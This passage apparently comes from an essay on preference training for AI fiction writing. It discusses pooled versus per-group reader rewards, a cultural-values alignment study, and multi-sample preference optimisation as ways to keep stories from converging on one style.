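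Criticism also offers a better test of a variant than whether it is different. A variant is worth keeping if some careful reader would choose it over the usual version and can point to what it gains. Ordinary preference data records the story in which the sisters don't make up and the one with muddled pronouns only as texts that lost, although only the first would pass this test. Collecting a reason with each minority vote would be enough to start telling them apart. Nobody seems to have trained a model of fiction this way.

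### Whose preferences, and for how many stories

Much of the harm in the first example comes from pooling readers who want different things. Suppose 95 per cent of one group want the sisters to make up and 95 per cent of another group don't. If developers recorded preferences by group and trained a separate reward for each, training would still exaggerate each group's majority preference, but it would override only one reader in 20.

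Dierking and colleagues tested a related method on cultural values. The developer sets a target share for each perspective, and training maximises reward while keeping the model close to those shares. The method brought a model's answers on one cultural question closer to the target while its reward on another improved. They also found that models trained towards one side often could no longer recognise which answer fitted the other side, and that extra training on this task restored much of their ability to argue for that side. A developer could try similar training with fiction, by teaching a model to recognise which of two endings a romance reader would choose. This is untested, and choosing the groups of readers would be contentious, since many people read both romance and literary fiction and want different things from each.

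Scoring stories one at a time can't solve the problem of the editor with sixty versions of Mara at the window, so several researchers now train models on groups of texts. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) optimises quality and variety of meaning together. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) compares pairs of groups instead of pairs of texts. A Llama model trained this way on groups of five wrote fiction that scored higher on a 14-point rubric than fiction from a model trained on single texts.

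These groups usually contain several answers to one prompt, which few users ever see. The editor's sixty stories came from sixty people with different prompts. To match that more closely, researchers could build each group from many users' requests and have experienced anthology editors judge it as a collection. Nobody appears to have tried this, probably because it takes so much reading. Comparing two sets of ten 2,000-word stories means reading 40,000 words. Chung and colleagues used summaries to compare sets of four, but summaries hide the stories' style. It might be easier to give an editor one set and ask which story to cut because another already does the same thing. That halves the reading and identifies the two stories that are too alike.
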